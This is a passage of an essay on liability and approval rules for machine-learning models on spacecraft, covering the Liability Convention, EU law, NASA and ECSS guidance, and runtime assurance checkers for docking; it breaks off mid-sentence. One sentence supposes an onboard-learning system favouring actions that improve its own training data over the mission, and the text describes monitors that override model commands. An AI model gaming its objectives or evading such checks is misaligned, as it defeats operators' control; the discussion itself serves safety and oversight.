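The Liability Convention of 1972 expanded Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty into rules for making claims. A launching State is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. The claimant has to prove that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The launching State can avoid liability only to the extent that it proves the damage resulted from gross negligence, or intent to cause damage, on the claimant's side. It cannot use this defence if the damage resulted from its own activities and those activities broke international law.

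When a space object damages another State's space object anywhere other than on the Earth's surface, the launching State is liable only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. Pedrazzi describes people on the ground as innocent victims, whereas satellite operators have chosen to take part in a dangerous activity.

The Convention does not define fault. According to Li, the drafters deliberately left out a definition because collisions seemed unlikely at the time and arguing over the standard would have delayed the treaty. So the problem is older than onboard AI. Pedrazzi warned in 2008 that fault would be hard to apply to collisions in orbit because space had no clear standards of diligence.

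The Convention defines "damage" as death, injury, or the loss of or damage to property, and Pedrazzi concludes that this chiefly concerns physical damage from an impact. Many of the mistakes a learned model can make therefore give nobody a claim. An agency that loses its own rover in a hole has no other State to claim from. Scientists whose images a satellite deletes have probably suffered no damage in this sense, so the Convention would not compensate them, though someone may still owe them an explanation.

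Only a State can claim compensation, either for itself or for its people and companies, and it must do so through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching State. If the two sides have not settled after a further year, either can demand a Claims Commission, which normally has three members. The award is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. The Commission must publish its award with reasons, which would make it a forum in Bovens's sense, though a weak one. The Convention does not oblige a launching State to hand over a model, its test results or its decision record.

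### The only claim so far

Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite with a nuclear power source, fell on northern Canada on 24 January 1978. It scattered fragments, some of them lethally radioactive, over a vast uninhabited area. On 23 January 1979, just inside the time limit, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the search and clean-up. Pedrazzi recounts that the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay about half, without expressly accepting liability under the Liability Convention. Li knew of no other application of the Convention as of early 2025. Orbital Radar's glossary entry *Liability Convention (1972)*, which its publisher reviewed in September 2026, also lists Cosmos 954 as the only one.

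Lawyers can learn little about machine-learning software from Cosmos 954. The satellite came down on land, where liability does not depend on fault, and diplomats settled the matter without a Claims Commission. No State has yet used the Convention to claim for a collision in orbit, let alone one that involved a retrained model. Everything written about such a collision is therefore based on legal texts, from which lawyers can work out the possible readings but not which one a commission would adopt.

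### A collision after a ground update

Suppose a company in State A operates a satellite under a licence from A, which also registers the satellite. The company buys a launch from State B's territory. Eighteen months later, a developer in State C retrains the model that chooses the satellite's avoidance manoeuvres. The company accepts the new version and uploads it. The satellite then manoeuvres into the path of a satellite belonging to a company in State D, and the two collide.

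| Step | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and registration | Must authorise and supervise the operator; holds jurisdiction and control | No role yet | No role yet |
| Launch | Launching State, through its company's purchase | Launching State, through its territory | No role yet |
| Retraining and upload | Must still supervise; still a launching State | Still a launching State | Not a launching State; perhaps responsible for the developer under Article VI |
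| Collision in orbit | Liable to D if A, or someone for whom A is responsible, was at fault | D can seek the whole sum from B, which can then seek repayment from A | No liability under the Convention; the developer may face a lawsuit |

State B is a launching State because the launch used its territory. Granting a licence does not by itself make State A one. If A's government had bought the launch, A would plainly have procured it and so be a launching State. When a private company buys the launch, lawyers who follow the prevailing reading of Article VI can treat the purchase as A's own act. Registration strengthens their case, because the Registration Convention of 1975 places the duty to register on launching States. By registering the spacecraft, A has in effect accepted that it is one.

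The retraining does not change which States are launching States. The Convention defines a launching State by its part in the launch, which was over long before the developer began work, and not by who owns or controls the satellite or who wrote its software. An upload therefore cannot make C a launching State or release B, even if B has had nothing to do with the satellite since the launch. The same is true of onboard adaptation and of any later update.

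Graham and colleagues consider another argument for treating a State like C as a launching State. A "space object" includes its component parts, and an AI system that nobody could remove without crippling the satellite might count as a component part. A State that procured the launch of that system would then be a launching State. They acknowledge that this reading is far from generally accepted. Most support has gone to a literal reading of "object", and the same logic would make ordinary software a space object. The argument is even harder to make after a ground update, because nobody launched the new model, which reached the satellite by radio.

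State D must then prove fault. On the prevailing reading, A is responsible for the operator. It is less clear that A is responsible for the developer, a foreign contractor under C's authority, so D would do better to base its claim on the operator's own decisions. The operator may have uploaded the new version without comparing it with the old one, or without testing it on close encounters of this kind. If A's regulator issued a licence that did not require the operator to report changes to the model, A itself may also have been at fault in its supervision.

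If D can prove fault on A's side, it can probably collect from B as well. Article V of the Convention makes States that launch an object together jointly liable for the damage, and it counts the State whose territory is used for the launch as a participant. D may seek the entire sum from either A or B, and any agreement between them on how to divide the cost does not bind D. B might argue that Article III makes it liable only if B itself was at fault. The text does not expressly rule that out, but accepting the argument would remove much of the protection that joint liability gives to victims.

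State C owes nothing under the Convention. D's company could still sue the developer in C's courts, under whatever law applies there. It could instead sue the operator in A's courts, but D could not pursue a treaty claim for the same damage during that case. The operator might recover its losses from the developer under their contract. Graham and colleagues observe that contracts and insurance have become central to planning commercial missions because the treaty is untested.

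Liability depends heavily on where the damage occurs. If A's satellite had fallen on a house in D, A and B would be absolutely liable, whatever the model had done. If wreckage from the collision fell on a fifth State, that State could claim from the launching States of both satellites without proving fault, even though D was not at fault. The launching States would then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if they could not establish it.

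The Convention does not cover damage that a launching State's object causes to that State's nationals. Li points out that, as more States take part in each launch, a victim's own government is more likely to be one of the liable parties.

### Whether an autonomous decision can involve fault

Li argues that the fault rule suits a time when people controlled spacecraft directly and lawyers could follow a fairly clear chain from human error to damage. A learning system's decisions may be unpredictable and hard to decipher. Where several systems interact, it may be unclear whether the one that analysed the data or the one that acted on it went wrong. Without a standard of care, nobody can show objectively that the system made a "faulty" decision. Li fears that a State could avoid liability by arguing that it breached no standard because the software acted autonomously.

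Stefan-Michael Wedenig, a space lawyer at McGill University, argues in *The International Responsibility of States for AI-enabled Space Activities* (2025) that negligence is a general principle of law and can be used to define "fault". Lawyers usually judge negligence by asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen and done. Wedenig warns that, under this test, a State that uses AI might escape liability for damage in space altogether.

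Wedenig argues against writing new law, although most authors in the field favour it. In the book, Wedenig says the rules on State responsibility, State liability and treaties are sufficient together, although the Liability Convention alone does not deal well with every case. Graham and colleagues report a related proposal that would require launching States to authorise and supervise every "intelligent" object and make them liable for the damage it causes. They expect States to resist paying for damage caused by a badly designed model that another launching State chose.

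Li and Wedenig therefore agree that the fault rule may let a State escape liability, but they disagree about whether other existing rules make up for it. If a State has a duty to supervise regardless of what its satellites' software does, an autonomous decision does not excuse a failure to supervise. But a State could supervise well and its satellite could still be in a collision. D would then have no breach to complain of unless the prevailing reading of Article VI applies and the operator has broken some obligation.

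Li's argument is weak on whose fault counts. Under the Convention, the fault must be that of a State or of persons for whom it is responsible. A model is not such a person, so D has to show that somebody was negligent in retraining, testing, accepting or supervising the model, not that the model itself was negligent. After a ground update, those human acts are recent and probably well documented. Foreseeability may also require less than Li assumes. Like Himmelreich's commander, an operator can foresee a kind of error, such as a retrained model misjudging close encounters, without foreseeing the particular collision. No Claims Commission has had to decide how specific the foresight must be.

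Onboard adaptation gives Li a stronger case. Even if an operator tests the learning method, limits it and monitors the results, the satellite might still learn something that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. D would then receive nothing, just as it would if a well-made valve failed without warning. The States that wrote the Convention chose a rule that leaves collisions without fault uncompensated. Learned software also makes fault much harder to prove, because D has to find the operator's mistake in a model it cannot inspect, with no agreed standard to measure it against. The operator's decision records could be its best proof of care, but the Convention gives D no right to see them.

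### Proposals for changing the rules

Li proposes three amendments to the Convention. The first would extend the definition of a launching State to include private companies and States that procure or control the AI running a space object. The second would limit absolute liability for damage on Earth to cases where nobody had properly certified the AI for use in space. In other cases, the victim would have to prove fault. The third would add standards of care that classify systems by their level of autonomy and set stricter requirements where people have less control.

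The standards of care would fill the gap that Pedrazzi identified and would help D whether or not the satellite used a learned model. The wider definition could make C or the developer liable in the example above. But if control of the AI makes a State liable, the list of liable States could change with every update, and D would have to find out which version was running before it knew whom to approach. Li does not resolve this difficulty, which the present definition avoids because the launch happens only once.

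Li's least persuasive proposal is to change the rule of absolute liability. Li considers it unfair to hold a State absolutely liable for decisions it did not control, and argues that victims can now obtain much more information about space technology than they could in 1972. But a victim cannot learn from public information about spacecraft how a particular operator retrained a particular model. Moreover, Pedrazzi describes absolute liability as a fair way to spread the cost of a useful but dangerous activity. That justification is stronger if States cannot predict what their satellites will do. Li does accept that the present rule should remain until certification standards exist and are widely accepted.

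Graham and colleagues suggest a protocol, an additional treaty that would clarify terms such as "fault" and "gross negligence" and extend the definition of "space object" to software. In the four-State case, the extended definition would remove any doubt that damage caused by the software counts as damage caused by the satellite. The protocol would not obviously make C liable, because C would still not have launched the satellite or procured its launch. It would also bind only the States that ratified it, and Graham and colleagues note that governments have not agreed on a new space treaty since the 1979 Moon Agreement.

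They also discuss a special register of space objects that use AI. It could list the model's type, purpose, creator and operator, the launching State and the general nature of the training data. Companies may be reluctant to disclose this much. If a model changes after launch, the register would also need an entry for each version, which their list does not include.

Graham and colleagues expect treaty reform to be slow, so they prefer a bottom-up approach. Expert bodies would write guidelines, States would make them binding through national law, and binding international agreements might follow. For example, a State could require an AI impact assessment before licensing a satellite, and insurers might ask for one even where the law did not. Technical standards could also help prove fault, since a State that adopts a standard and then ignores it can hardly claim it was unaware of the risk.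 In their 2024 journal article on the same subject, *Navigating AI-lien Terrain*, Graham and colleagues describe their work as a preliminary foundation for further discussion.

In *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a working group of the International Institute of Space Law, an association of space lawyers, proposes a United Nations resolution on AI governance in space, a new working group on the subject, and the addition of AI guidelines to an international code of conduct for space activities. It also looks to aviation and shipping for models of liability and insurance, including the Montreal Convention, which governs airlines' liability to passengers. The institute's president, Kai-Uwe Schrogl, presents the study as a contribution to discussion, not a formal position of the institute. A code of conduct or a General Assembly resolution would not normally bind States, but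 either could help to show what a careful operator does.

### The case for holding the developer's State responsible

In *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, a commentary for McGill, Wedenig proposes a way to hold State C responsible without amending any treaty. Wedenig considers work on Earth an "activity in outer space" if people direct it primarily and intentionally towards space, which includes developing specialised software for spacecraft. On this view, the activity is "national" to the State with jurisdiction over the developer. Wedenig argues that only that State can effectively authorise and supervise the developer, so it must do so under Article VI and is responsible for the consequences.

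Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in a conference paper also called *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, make the claim more cautiously. They find that Article VI can be read to include the developer's State, and argue that this State is generally best placed to control how the software develops. They conclude that governments promoting AI may not realise what they could be held responsible for.

This argument suits a ground update well because retraining is a new activity after launch, so it does not matter that C had no part in the launch. A would remain responsible alongside C, since Pedrazzi's reading allows several responsible States. But responsibility is different from liability under the Convention, and D would have to show that C had breached an obligation, perhaps by failing to supervise the developer at all.

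The argument also needs a limit, because if every product designed for space makes its maker's State responsible, then so does a bolt supplier's product. Wedenig's focus on specialised software helps to set one, but a developer might build a general model that the operator later adapts for a satellite. Wedenig adds in a footnote that engineers in several countries may work on the same software, which could make several States responsible. C would also face a practical obstacle, because it can supervise how the developer trains a model, but A's operator decides whether to fly it. Wedenig doubts that States have yet passed adequate laws for supervising AI in space.

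### Updates and learning under the EU Product Liability Directive

Victims can sue in national courts whatever happens between governments, and the European Union is changing the rules for some of those lawsuits. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that an official correction settled in May 2026. The 1985 law still governs earlier products, so a satellite already in orbit would normally remain under it, although a new machine-learning model that a company sold separately might count as its own product.

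The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers compensation, whereas the EU AI Act regulates AI systems themselves. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, and the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, add that the law should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

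Several provisions deal directly with change after sale:

- In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to go on learning after the product enters the market or service.
- A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at that time. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, so long as the cause was within its control.
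- A product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates, directly or through another company.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

A manufacturer that can still upload new models cannot argue in its defence that the software was sound at launch. It may have another defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer had control. The manufacturer's own ignorance of how its model had adapted would not be enough, because the test is what science in general could have discovered. Member States may remove this defence in some circumstances.

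The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. The Liability Convention gives State D no comparable help.

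None of this would help D's company much. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, for death, injury, damage to property or the destruction of data. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used exclusively for professional purposes, and to data used even partly for professional purposes. The recitals also rule out pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or damage of a kind the directive covers. A company's claim for a commercial satellite would fail on more than one of these grounds, as would an agency's claim for a lost rover or its deleted images. A person injured by falling debris in the EU would have a better claim, but might still have to argue that a machine operating in orbit had been placed on the market or put into service "in the Union", as the definitions require.

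### The proposed EU Space Act

The EU Space Act, which would set common rules for space activities across the Union, is still a proposal. The EPP Group's statement *EPP boosts competitiveness in space* calls it "a planned new law". The European Parliament's industry committee backed the plans in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). Parliament and the member governments must both agree to a text before it can become law. SatNews reported the governments' opposition on 8 December in *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026).

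The Brussels Times lists three main subjects for the Act: safety, including congestion and collision risk; the security and resilience of equipment in space; and sustainability. Rules on collision risk could matter for liability even if they never mentioned learned models, because a State whose satellite had been hit could cite them as evidence of what a careful operator should have done. Graham and colleagues would use technical standards in the same way.

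## Agency standards and regulations on approving and changing a model

An operator accused of carelessness with a learned model would normally defend itself by citing the standards it followed. Space agencies have binding rules on changing a spacecraft's software, but they wrote them for software in general. Their documents on machine learning are newer and mostly advisory. Under both, each project decides who may approve a retrained model.

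### NASA's advice on machine learning

NASA's guidance on machine learning, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* (topic 8.25 of its online software engineering handbook), covers learned models of every kind, from development to retirement, although much of it concerns large language models. It recommends that, until the agency has a fuller policy, projects limit AI to uses that are not safety-critical unless "the appropriate authority" has approved a safety case and risk controls. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. It sets out the hazards, the measures against them, the operating conditions and the risk that remains. Reviewers should examine it at the key decision points, where NASA decides whether a project may enter its next phase.

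NASA's procedural requirements for software engineering, NPR 7150.2D (NASA, 2022), apply the term "safety-critical" to anything that could lead to severe injury, major damage or mission failure. A model that steers an uncrewed probe to a landing would probably qualify, but one that ranks rocks for study probably would not. Projects must assess each software component against the criteria in a separate NASA standard.

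NASA advises projects to choose an oversight mode for a model in use. A person can be in the loop and approve actions, on the loop and able to interrupt them, or out of the loop. The project should document the limits of the system's authority and what happens in situations outside those limits. It should also measure how well oversight works, for example by how often people override the system. On a distant spacecraft that figure could mislead, because operators who learn of a decision 20 minutes late will rarely override even a bad one.

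The advice on changing a model is more specific. Projects should monitor for drift and set thresholds and criteria for retraining in advance. They should keep the model, its training data and its test data under version control, and record why they chose each configuration, so that someone could recreate the model later. They should also write rollback procedures, and use a version's measured performance to decide whether to promote or withdraw it.

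In a summary for managers on the same page, NASA states that "no provable means yet exists" to certify machine learning for safety-critical roles, and that projects must therefore keep human oversight and independent verification. But further down, NASA allows managers to use AI as safety-critical code. To do so, the project must develop and vet its plan for development, training and testing, and be able to explain why it is using AI there and whether the AI will act with or without other checks.

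These passages are compatible if vetting means accepting a known risk rather than certifying that the model is safe. But they differ on who decides. The opening recommendation calls for approval by an unnamed authority, while the later passage can be read as letting the project vet its own plan. A team that wanted to fly a safety-critical model could cite the later passage and never seek outside approval.

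Nearly all of this is advice. NPR 7150.2D refers to the handbook for recommended practices, and NASA uses "should" for good practices that are optional. But topic 8.25 also reminds managers that a learned model has to meet all applicable requirements of NPR 7150.2, which are binding.

### NASA's binding rules for software in operation

NASA's NPR 7150.2D took effect on 8 March 2022 and expires on 8 March 2027. In a May 2026 article on the handbook, NASA mentioned a plan for the next edition, 7150.2E. In the current edition, "shall" marks a mandatory action. The rules bind NASA's headquarters and centres, but they bind contractors and JPL only as far as a contract says so. Finding out which rules govern a change to Perseverance's software would therefore start with JPL's contract. NASA does not apply the document retroactively to work that began before it took effect, but the responsible directorate,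 with the Chief Engineer's approval, decides how it applies to the current and future phases of existing projects.

These rules apply to a retrained model even if only its numbers have changed, because NASA defines software to include the data that a computer system uses to operate. One rule, which fits an update sent from the ground almost exactly, requires the project manager to develop acceptance tests for any "loaded or uplinked data, rules, and code" that affects how the software behaves. According to a note on the rule, the tests should cover both normal and abnormal conditions.

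NASA's *SWE-193*, the handbook's page on the rule's history, shows that the rule first appeared in revision C, in 2019, and carries the remark "Class A or B only". Class A is software for human spaceflight, and Class B is software that an uncrewed spacecraft needs for its main objectives. Software for CubeSats and other small satellites falls into Class C. If the remark still holds, the rule does not cover the cheap missions on which a team might most readily try out a learned model. However, requirements to record and audit software versions also apply to Classes C and D.

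Several other requirements in NPR 7150.2D bear on a change after launch:

- The project must maintain the software to the standards of its class for as long as it is in use.
- It must run regression tests, which show that a change has not introduced defects into software that already worked.
- It must describe each released version, and track and evaluate changes.
- It must identify the people or groups with authority to approve changes.
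- When it retires the software, it must identify which records and tools to archive, where they will be and how people can get access to them.

Regression testing is harder for a learned model than for ordinary code. A programmer who corrects one rule can usually tell which other parts of the program depend on it and concentrate the tests there. Retraining may change every parameter in a model, so the new version may misclassify an image that the old one classified correctly, for no visible reason. The team therefore has no sound basis for skipping any of the earlier tests.

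The rules for safety-critical code are the least suited to learned models. NASA requires tests of such code to achieve 100 per cent modified condition/decision coverage. If a rover must stop when it tilts too far or its wheels slip, for example, the tests have to show that tilt alone can change the outcome and that slipping alone can too. This works well for written rules, but a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, with few written decisions to test. A team might reach full coverage with a handful of images and learn almost nothing about whether the network can recognise a cliff.

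NASA acknowledges in topic 8.25 that traditional code coverage does not apply to neural networks, and asks projects to show instead that each component of the network affects its outputs. ECSS describes a similar measure, the share of a network's units that the test inputs activate, but treats it only as a proxy for test quality. A network could pass either check and still misidentify a hazard such as a cliff.

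NASA's technical authorities, senior specialists outside the project's chain of command, can waive the coverage requirement if the project gives its reasons, and the one who grants the waiver must sign it. For an ordinary change to a model, the rules require only that someone have the authority to approve it, and each project decides who.

These rules are poorly suited to models that keep learning on board. Nobody uplinks the new parameters, so the rule on acceptance tests probably does not apply each time the model changes. NASA also requires safety-critical and mission-critical software to detect inadvertent changes to its memory and recover to a known safe state. Learning changes the stored parameters by design, so the software would need some way to distinguish learning from corruption.

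### The European handbook on frozen models and retraining

The machine learning handbook that ECSS issued in November 2024 is also advisory. It supports the binding ECSS standards without adding requirements, and ECSS disclaims liability for any damage from its use. The handbook acknowledges that each project defines its own standards for AI, so a project that departs from it breaks no rule unless a contract makes the handbook binding.

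The ECSS handbook covers software in categories B, C and D, but not category A. The categories depend on what a failure could cause and on whether anything else would prevent the harm. Software belongs to category A if it is involved in a function whose failure could be catastrophic, for example by killing someone or destroying a launch site, and nothing compensates for the software's errors. It belongs to category B if there is a suitable safeguard, which can be hardware, category A software or an operational procedure.

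The exclusion therefore still allows a learned model to contribute to a function whose failure could kill people, provided that an accepted safeguard prevents its errors from causing that harm. ECSS warns that category B software could have safety-critical effects. Its example is a model that estimates the distance to another spacecraft during a rendezvous. A collision would be catastrophic, and a conventional program checks the model's estimates. An operational procedure is a weaker safeguard far from Earth because a controller may be unable to act in time.

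The loss of a mission ranks one step below catastrophic, so a model that could cause it, with no safeguard, would belong to category B and fall within the handbook's scope. On an uncrewed spacecraft, a team could therefore follow the handbook and still use a learned model that could end the mission.

ECSS takes its definitions of learning from aviation. In offline learning, the model is frozen at the end of the development phase, while in online learning its parameters can change based on data acquired during operation. These definitions suit frozen models and onboard adaptation well, but a ground update has features of both. Each update is most naturally read as a new development phase that ends with a new frozen model. On that reading, the team should repeat the handbook's checks for every update, although ECSS does not say so.

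In the handbook, ECSS considers training aboard the spacecraft unlikely in the near future and leaves it out of scope. It notes that nobody on board can label new examples and that a broken sensor could bias what the model learns. Possible remedies include automatic checks on the data or regular samples sent to Earth for review. A later passage advises anyone whose model retrains itself continuously to consider safeguards that would keep its performance within safe limits, but does not describe them.

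ECSS also gives three reasons for preferring to retrain all but rather simple models on the ground. Training needs special computing equipment. Checking that a new version has not become worse requires sending large amounts of data to the developers. A system that retrains on board might also favour actions that produce data useful for its own training over actions that serve the mission. For example, a rover might keep photographing the kind of rock it already recognises well, which would raise its measured accuracy but produce less useful science.

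The handbook has more to offer on ground updates. ECSS strongly advises designing the system so that operators can securely upload new parameters, or a whole new algorithm. They should not replace the old version all at once, because the new one may perform worse or even lock the system. ECSS describes three ways to introduce it:

- In shadow deployment, both versions run but only the old one's outputs take effect, and the development team compares the results.
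- In canary deployment, the new version handles a small share of cases, and the share grows if it does well.
- In blue-green deployment, as ECSS uses the term, the software sends each input to whichever version performs better on inputs of that type.

When two versions of a model make decisions in the same week, the date of a decision no longer identifies the version that made it, which complicates any later inquiry. The decision record therefore has to store the version with every decision. ECSS recommends keeping the original model and stable earlier versions, and logging inputs, outputs and how close the outputs came to their limits. It also accepts that a spacecraft has little room for logs and little capacity to transmit them, so the team has to select what to keep. If the team leaves out the version number, reviewers may be unable to recover it.

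The ECSS handbook explains in some detail how to prepare and introduce an updated model, but it does not specify who should approve the update. The only people it mentions comparing the versions in shadow deployment are the developers, who would be judging their own work. It also does not specify how much better the new version has to be, or whether a change to the model should reopen the review that accepted the original.

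### How aviation separates frozen and learning models

The definitions ECSS borrowed come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are frozen when they enter service and leaves online learning for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing, and treats them as separate safety assurance problems. Both documents are guidance, not law.

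Industry has been slow to produce a detailed standard for learned models in aircraft. According to ECSS, a joint working group of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, began work in 2019 and has more than 500 members. Its standard for developing and certifying these models was due in 2023, but ECSS still listed it as planned in November 2024.

Aviation's greater advantage is its older rules about who approves a change. A manufacturer needs a type certificate, the official approval of an aircraft's design, and cannot alter the design without further approval from the regulator or, for many changes, from a design organisation that the regulator has authorised. A retrained model would be a design change, so its approver would be identifiable before retraining began. A model that adapted in flight would change the approved design without anyone's approval, which is a good reason for regulators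 to begin with frozen models.

Uncrewed spacecraft have no certificate comparable to aviation's. A government may license a private satellite, but an agency such as NASA approves its own spacecraft and any changes to them. Aviation's distinction between frozen and learning models would help a space project describe its software, but the project would still have no outside approver.

### Planned changes and event logs under the EU AI Act

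The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding and directly addresses systems that change after sale. A provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it enters the market or service. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

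This allows a provider to have a range of future changes assessed together. The protection this gives depends on how precisely the provider describes the changes. An assessor can test a statement that five parameters may move within fixed ranges and that accuracy on a named set of images will not fall below a given figure, but cannot test a statement that the model will improve with experience. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so even here the approver may belong to the organisation that built the model.

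The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations and substantial modifications. Providers and users must keep any logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. A probe can take years to reach its target, so an operator that kept logs for only six months might still have the description of a model but no record of what it did.

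These duties probably do not apply to most spacecraft. The main reason is that the duties on planned changes and logs cover only high-risk systems, and neither of the annexes that define those systems mentions spacecraft. The aviation law in one annex concerns aircraft. The Act contains no exemption for space, but it excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model on a planetary rover might qualify for the research exclusion, though the text does not mention exploration.

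The closest high-risk entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which might include software that keeps a communications satellite working. But a recital links "critical digital infrastructure" to the digital infrastructure section of another EU law, and that law lists space in a separate section. A model that selects rocks or deletes cloudy images is very unlikely to be high-risk, however the entry is read.

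The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its original text applied the rules for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and those for products under existing EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Summaries of the 2024 text may therefore be out of date, so it is safer to take the dates from the Act as amended.

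### One retrained classifier under the NASA and European documents

In the earlier example, a model picks rocks for a rover's spectrometer. Three years after landing, dust on the camera has made the model less accurate, so the team retrains it on Earth with recent images and wants to upload the new version. Under NASA's rules, the model is probably Class B software if the spectrometer is one of the rover's primary instruments, and probably Class C otherwise. It would fall into one of the lower categories in the European scheme, because a badly chosen rock wastes time but does not endanger the rover.

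| Step | NASA's documents | European handbook | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to retrain | Set drift thresholds and retraining criteria in advance (advice) | Monitor performance in operation (advice) | Neither names anyone |
| Accept the new images and labels | Software assurance staff approve how the team prepares and validates data (advice) | Involve experts in labelling; check data quality again (advice) | NASA suggests assurance staff; ECSS names nobody |
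| Accept the test results | Run acceptance and regression tests (binding) | Test again after compressing the model (advice) | NASA makes the project manager responsible for setting criteria and evaluating results; ECSS names nobody |
| Authorise the upload | Identify who may authorise changes (binding) | Provide a secure means of upload (advice) | Each NASA project chooses; ECSS names nobody |
| Let the new version act | Promote it or roll it back according to measured performance (advice) | Try it in shadow or on a few cases first (advice) | Neither names anyone |

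The missing approver matters most when the test results are mixed. Suppose that 95 per cent of the rocks the old model selects are worth studying, but that it finds only 80 per cent of the rocks worth studying. For the new model the figures are 85 and 96 per cent. Engineers call the first figure precision, *P*, and the second recall, *R*, and often combine them in an F1 score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

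The old model scores 0.87 and the new one 0.90. As a rule of thumb, ECSS advises developers to aim for a score above 0.9 and discard a model that scores below 0.8, but stresses that the acceptable level depends on the application. By this measure, the new model is better and just passes. However, 15 per cent of its selections are wasted, compared with 5 per cent of the old model's. Each wasted selection uses the rover's time and power, while each good rock the model misses may be lost permanently once the rover drives on.

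Software engineers cannot choose between the old and new models from the score, because the choice depends on what the mission values. The lead scientist might prefer the new model and the head of operations the old one. Both could cite the documents, which require or recommend a decision based on evidence but do not specify whose judgement prevails. If the rover later runs short of power after a week of worthless measurements, a review board would have test reports and version numbers but might not find anyone who had accepted the trade-off.

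NASA's rules provide a fallback by placing most duties on the project manager, who may delegate them, so a forum at least knows whom to ask first. For Classes A to C, NASA also describes it as best practice for an independent organisation outside the development team to approve the formal testing. The ECSS handbook does not assign these roles, so a European project would have to find equivalents in other ECSS standards or in its contracts.

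A project can close the gap without waiting for either body to revise its documents. NPR 7150.2D already requires a configuration management plan that sets out responsibilities and authority for controlling changes. The plan could name one person to approve new training data, another to accept a change in the balance between missed and wasted rocks, and a third to authorise the upload, with a deputy for each in case they leave during a long mission. If the model adapts on board, the plan would also have to name who sets the limits on learning, who may switch learning on, and who reviews the changes once contact resumes.

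## Ground tests and proofs of limits on a learned controller

Anyone who approves a retrained model before a spacecraft uses it has to rely mainly on evidence gathered on the ground. Engineers can test the model to measure how often it fails in the conditions they try. They can also put a separate checker between the model and the thrusters and prove that certain commands never get past it. Such a proof can stay valid when the model changes, whereas test results apply only to the version tested.

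### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance repeats the same steps each time the model issues a command. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, describe them for a small spacecraft docking with another:

1. The model proposes a command, u_model, such as a thrust along each axis.
2. A separate checker uses the laws of motion to predict what the command would do to a safety quantity, h(x). The state, x, is the spacecraft's position and velocity. Engineers define h so that it is zero or positive while the spacecraft respects a limit and negative once it breaks the limit.
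3. If h would stay at or above zero, the command passes unaltered. Otherwise the checker corrects it, or replaces it with a command from a verified backup controller.

Replacement is simple, but it discards the whole command even when a small change would have been enough. To correct the command instead, the checker solves an optimisation problem:

choose the u that minimises ‖u − u_model‖², subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

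Here u is the command that reaches the thrusters, and the double bars measure its distance from the model's proposal. The state's rate of change is the sum of f(x), its rate of change without thrust, and g(x)u, the effect of the command. The gradient ∇h(x) measures how strongly h depends on each part of the state, so multiplying it by that sum gives the rate of change of h. α is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The checker picks the command nearest to u_model among those for which the rate of change of h plus α(h) is at least zero.

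Engineers choose α to set how fast the spacecraft may approach the limit. If α(h) is 0.1h, for example, h may lose at most a tenth of its current value each second, so it can approach zero without crossing it. A steeper α lets the spacecraft fly nearer the limit before the checker intervenes, but leaves less time to react. Another docking proof, *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions* (2021), warns that a digital controller must update more often when α is steep.

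The formula contains none of the model's parameters. Dunlap and colleagues designed the checker to be independent of the main controller, which could also be a person. The checker is also ordinary written code, so NASA's coverage tests work on it as intended, whereas they reveal little about a neural network.

Dunlap and colleagues also plan for cases where correcting individual commands is not enough. After a fault, or when an operator wants to investigate odd behaviour, the spacecraft can switch to its backup controller and stay with it until someone confirms that a set condition has been met, with safe mode as the last resort. For docking, the backup can steer into a parking orbit, a closed loop around the target that needs no fuel to maintain. The spacecraft can circle there through a gap in contact until people have studied the data.

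### A speed limit for docking

Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, use a docking exercise with one main safety rule. The approaching spacecraft's speed relative to the target must not exceed

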